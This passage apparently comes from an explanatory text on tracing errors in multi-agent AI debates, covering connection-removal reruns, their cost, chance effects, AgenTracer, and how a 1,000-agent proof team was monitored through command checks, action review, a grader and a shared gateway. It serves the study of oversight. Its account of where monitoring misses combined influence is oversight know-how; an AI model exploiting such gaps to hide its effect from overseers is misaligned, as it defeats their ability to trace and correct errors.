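An overseer tracing an error would care most about connections with negative effects, because the group would have done better without them. Li and colleagues set these effects to zero because they wanted to explain successful collaboration. An overseer could keep the negative values, but would need to know the right answer to calculate the score. Without the right answer, rerunning the debate shows only whether a connection changed the result.

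Dense debates are harder to test this way. Six fully connected agents have 30 one-way connections, so running the full graph and each version with one connection removed five times takes 155 debates for a single question. A ring of six agents takes 65, and a hub takes 55.

Full connection can also make influence harder to trace. If an agent reads the same wrong answer from five peers, it may still adopt that answer when any one of them is blocked. Testing the connections one at a time could then show no effect for any of them, even though together they caused the error. Blocking several at once would reveal the effect, but there are 31 ways to block one or more of the five.

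Chance is also a problem, because agents often change their answers when rerun. If a group is right in three of five runs with a connection and two of five without it, the difference could easily be luck. The network that Li and colleagues trained avoids the need for repeated runs, but its predictions are weaker evidence about a particular failure than reruns of that debate.

*AgenTracer* (2025) applies the same idea to steps instead of connections. An analysing agent that knows the right answer corrects steps in failed runs to see which correction makes the result correct. *AgenTracer* also inserts errors into successful runs, and uses both kinds of data to train a model that locates errors.

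### Following a team of a thousand agents

Anthropic has run a team of 1,000 agents, far too many for anyone to follow by reading their messages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how the team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If the agents had been fully connected, they would have read 999,000 messages at each update. Instead, one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

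People monitored the team mainly through automatic checks. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The researchers had divided the project into 60 statements, and a grader checked each submitted proof. The researchers could therefore measure progress by counting proved statements, without following the agents' discussions. Every database request also passed through a single gateway, which would be a natural place to record which agent read which note.

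This works because a computer can check a mathematical proof and reject a faulty one even if nobody knows which agent caused the fault. Most questions that agents debate have no such check, so an overseer has to rely much more on records of what each agent read.
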